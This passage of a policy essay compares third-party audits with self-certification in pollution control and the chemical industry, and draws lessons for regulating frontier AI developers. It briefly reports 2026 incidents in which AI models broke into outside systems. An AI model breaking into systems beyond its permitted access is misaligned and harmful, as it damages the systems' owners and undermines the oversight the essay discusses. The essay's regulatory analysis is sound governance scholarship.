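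Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants with the state regulator. They kept the ordinary system for about half and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than an honest audit cost.
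- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures fell just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest auditors. Plants audited under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

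The experiment compared two kinds of outside audit, so it does not measure the benefit of replacing self-certification. It also tested the four changes together, so Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects experimentally. But it shows that an auditor who depends on the client may add little, and that firms respond when a truthful report reaches a regulator that can punish them.

In 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US chemical industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

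They compared members with other chemical companies using federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for a facility's size and type of production. Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved no faster. In some models, members appeared to improve more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

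King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test part of this advice. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. One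 possible reason is that the codes prescribed management practices, not emission levels, so a plant could earn its certificate without polluting less.

There is also evidence that the programme reduced accidents before certification. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. An alternative method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Chemical companies may have had good reasons of their own to prevent accidents, which destroy equipment and injure staff, whereas pollution mostly harms other people.

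The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo third-party audits and reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It does not compare members with non-members, so the question cannot be answered from the association's own figures.

Self-regulation may also depend on the enforcement around it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely when they had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

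Replacing self-certification can therefore improve safety, but hiring an outside assessor is not enough. The assessor has to measure something that matters, be able to report bad news without losing the client, and send the result to somebody who will act on it.

### Frontier AI on the six explanations

If nobody acts, AI developers can keep releasing models under frameworks they wrote themselves. Private spaceflight has a similar default. Senator Schiff's bill would reverse the default for AI by requiring government approval before release.

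Frontier AI has no agreed standard for how dangerous a model may be, and no test that would settle the question. Self-driving cars are further along, because people broadly agree on some of what a car should do, such as stop for a school bus.

Under the White House's Joint Commitment, each company will choose its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. Insurers might be a useful alternative because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could improve safety if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that the developers own together. Thomas (2026) is more sceptical, pointing out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only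 $500 million and that cybersecurity insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks.

The closest thing to a traceable failure is the series of incidents in 2026 in which models broke into outside systems. They happened shortly before the Joint Commitment, so they may have contributed to it. It is less clear that an outside audit would have prevented the incidents.

Leading AI developers have asked for regulation in general terms. Thomas argues that competition puts any company that spends more on safety by itself at a disadvantage, which should give developers the same interest in common rules that utilities had. But the utilities backed a specific law and built an organization to enforce it, while AI companies have so far agreed on voluntary measures.

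Data is the most favourable of the six factors. Officials in California and the EU already receive more information from developers than the FDA has about unreported food ingredients. They are in a similar position to regulators who receive mandatory crash reports on self-driving cars.

### Where the comparison is weak

AI changes much faster than aircraft or power lines. A defence contractor's certificate lasts three years and a European diagnostic certificate lasts up to five. Developers would replace an AI model several times in either period. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) therefore describes an audit before release as a moving target.

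A law can go out of date just as quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, which would have put such models below the law's cost threshold. The article argues from the history of industrial regulation that rules succeed only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. Rapid change could prevent entrenchment by forcing legislators to revisit the rules, or it could leave an obsolete rule in place while they catch up.

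There are also unusually few developers, perhaps a dozen by Thomas's estimate, compared with more than 1,400 organizations under the grid's standards and roughly 100,000 defence contractors. A small group can reach agreement more easily and needs fewer assessors. However, an auditor with a dozen possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether the rules worked. King and Lenox had thousands of facilities to compare and still could not be sure whether members had done worse.

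Immature tests create a more basic problem. In Gujarat, a second team could catch a false reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney. But two honest teams testing an AI model may disagree about what to measure, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes this question as more contested than which outcome to measure in a clinical trial or which airworthiness standard to apply. An independent auditor would remove the conflict of interest but wouldn't settle what to measure.

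Most of the earlier regimes failed one incident at a time. Investigators could study several Zodiac accidents before the last one, and FDA could take bad antibody tests off its list. Thomas argues that governments have to regulate AI in advance because the worst harms might be irreversible and beyond compensation. If so, they cannot wait for a visible failure to create support for replacing self-certification. Some AI harms, such as break-ins by models, do happen one at a time and allow for correction, and the histories are a better guide to those than to a catastrophe with no warning.

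### The more hopeful reading of aviation and nuclear power

Many researchers still think AI governance can learn from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that treats the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA as possible blueprints for AI regulators. Other researchers study nuclear liability law, or how the nuclear power and aviation industries report and investigate incidents.

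Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) find in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups were key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power. They argue that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise and resources to deal with new risks. Their hopeful view of voluntary programmes is a fair corrective to a set of cases that over-represents failure.

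The nuclear example also appears in the less hopeful literature, where King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited this industry body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Its members were few and faced little economic competition, and it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a company would not cooperate. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no US agency can yet order them to withdraw a dangerous model. The nuclear precedent therefore supports an industry body backed by a strong regulator more than an industry body alone.
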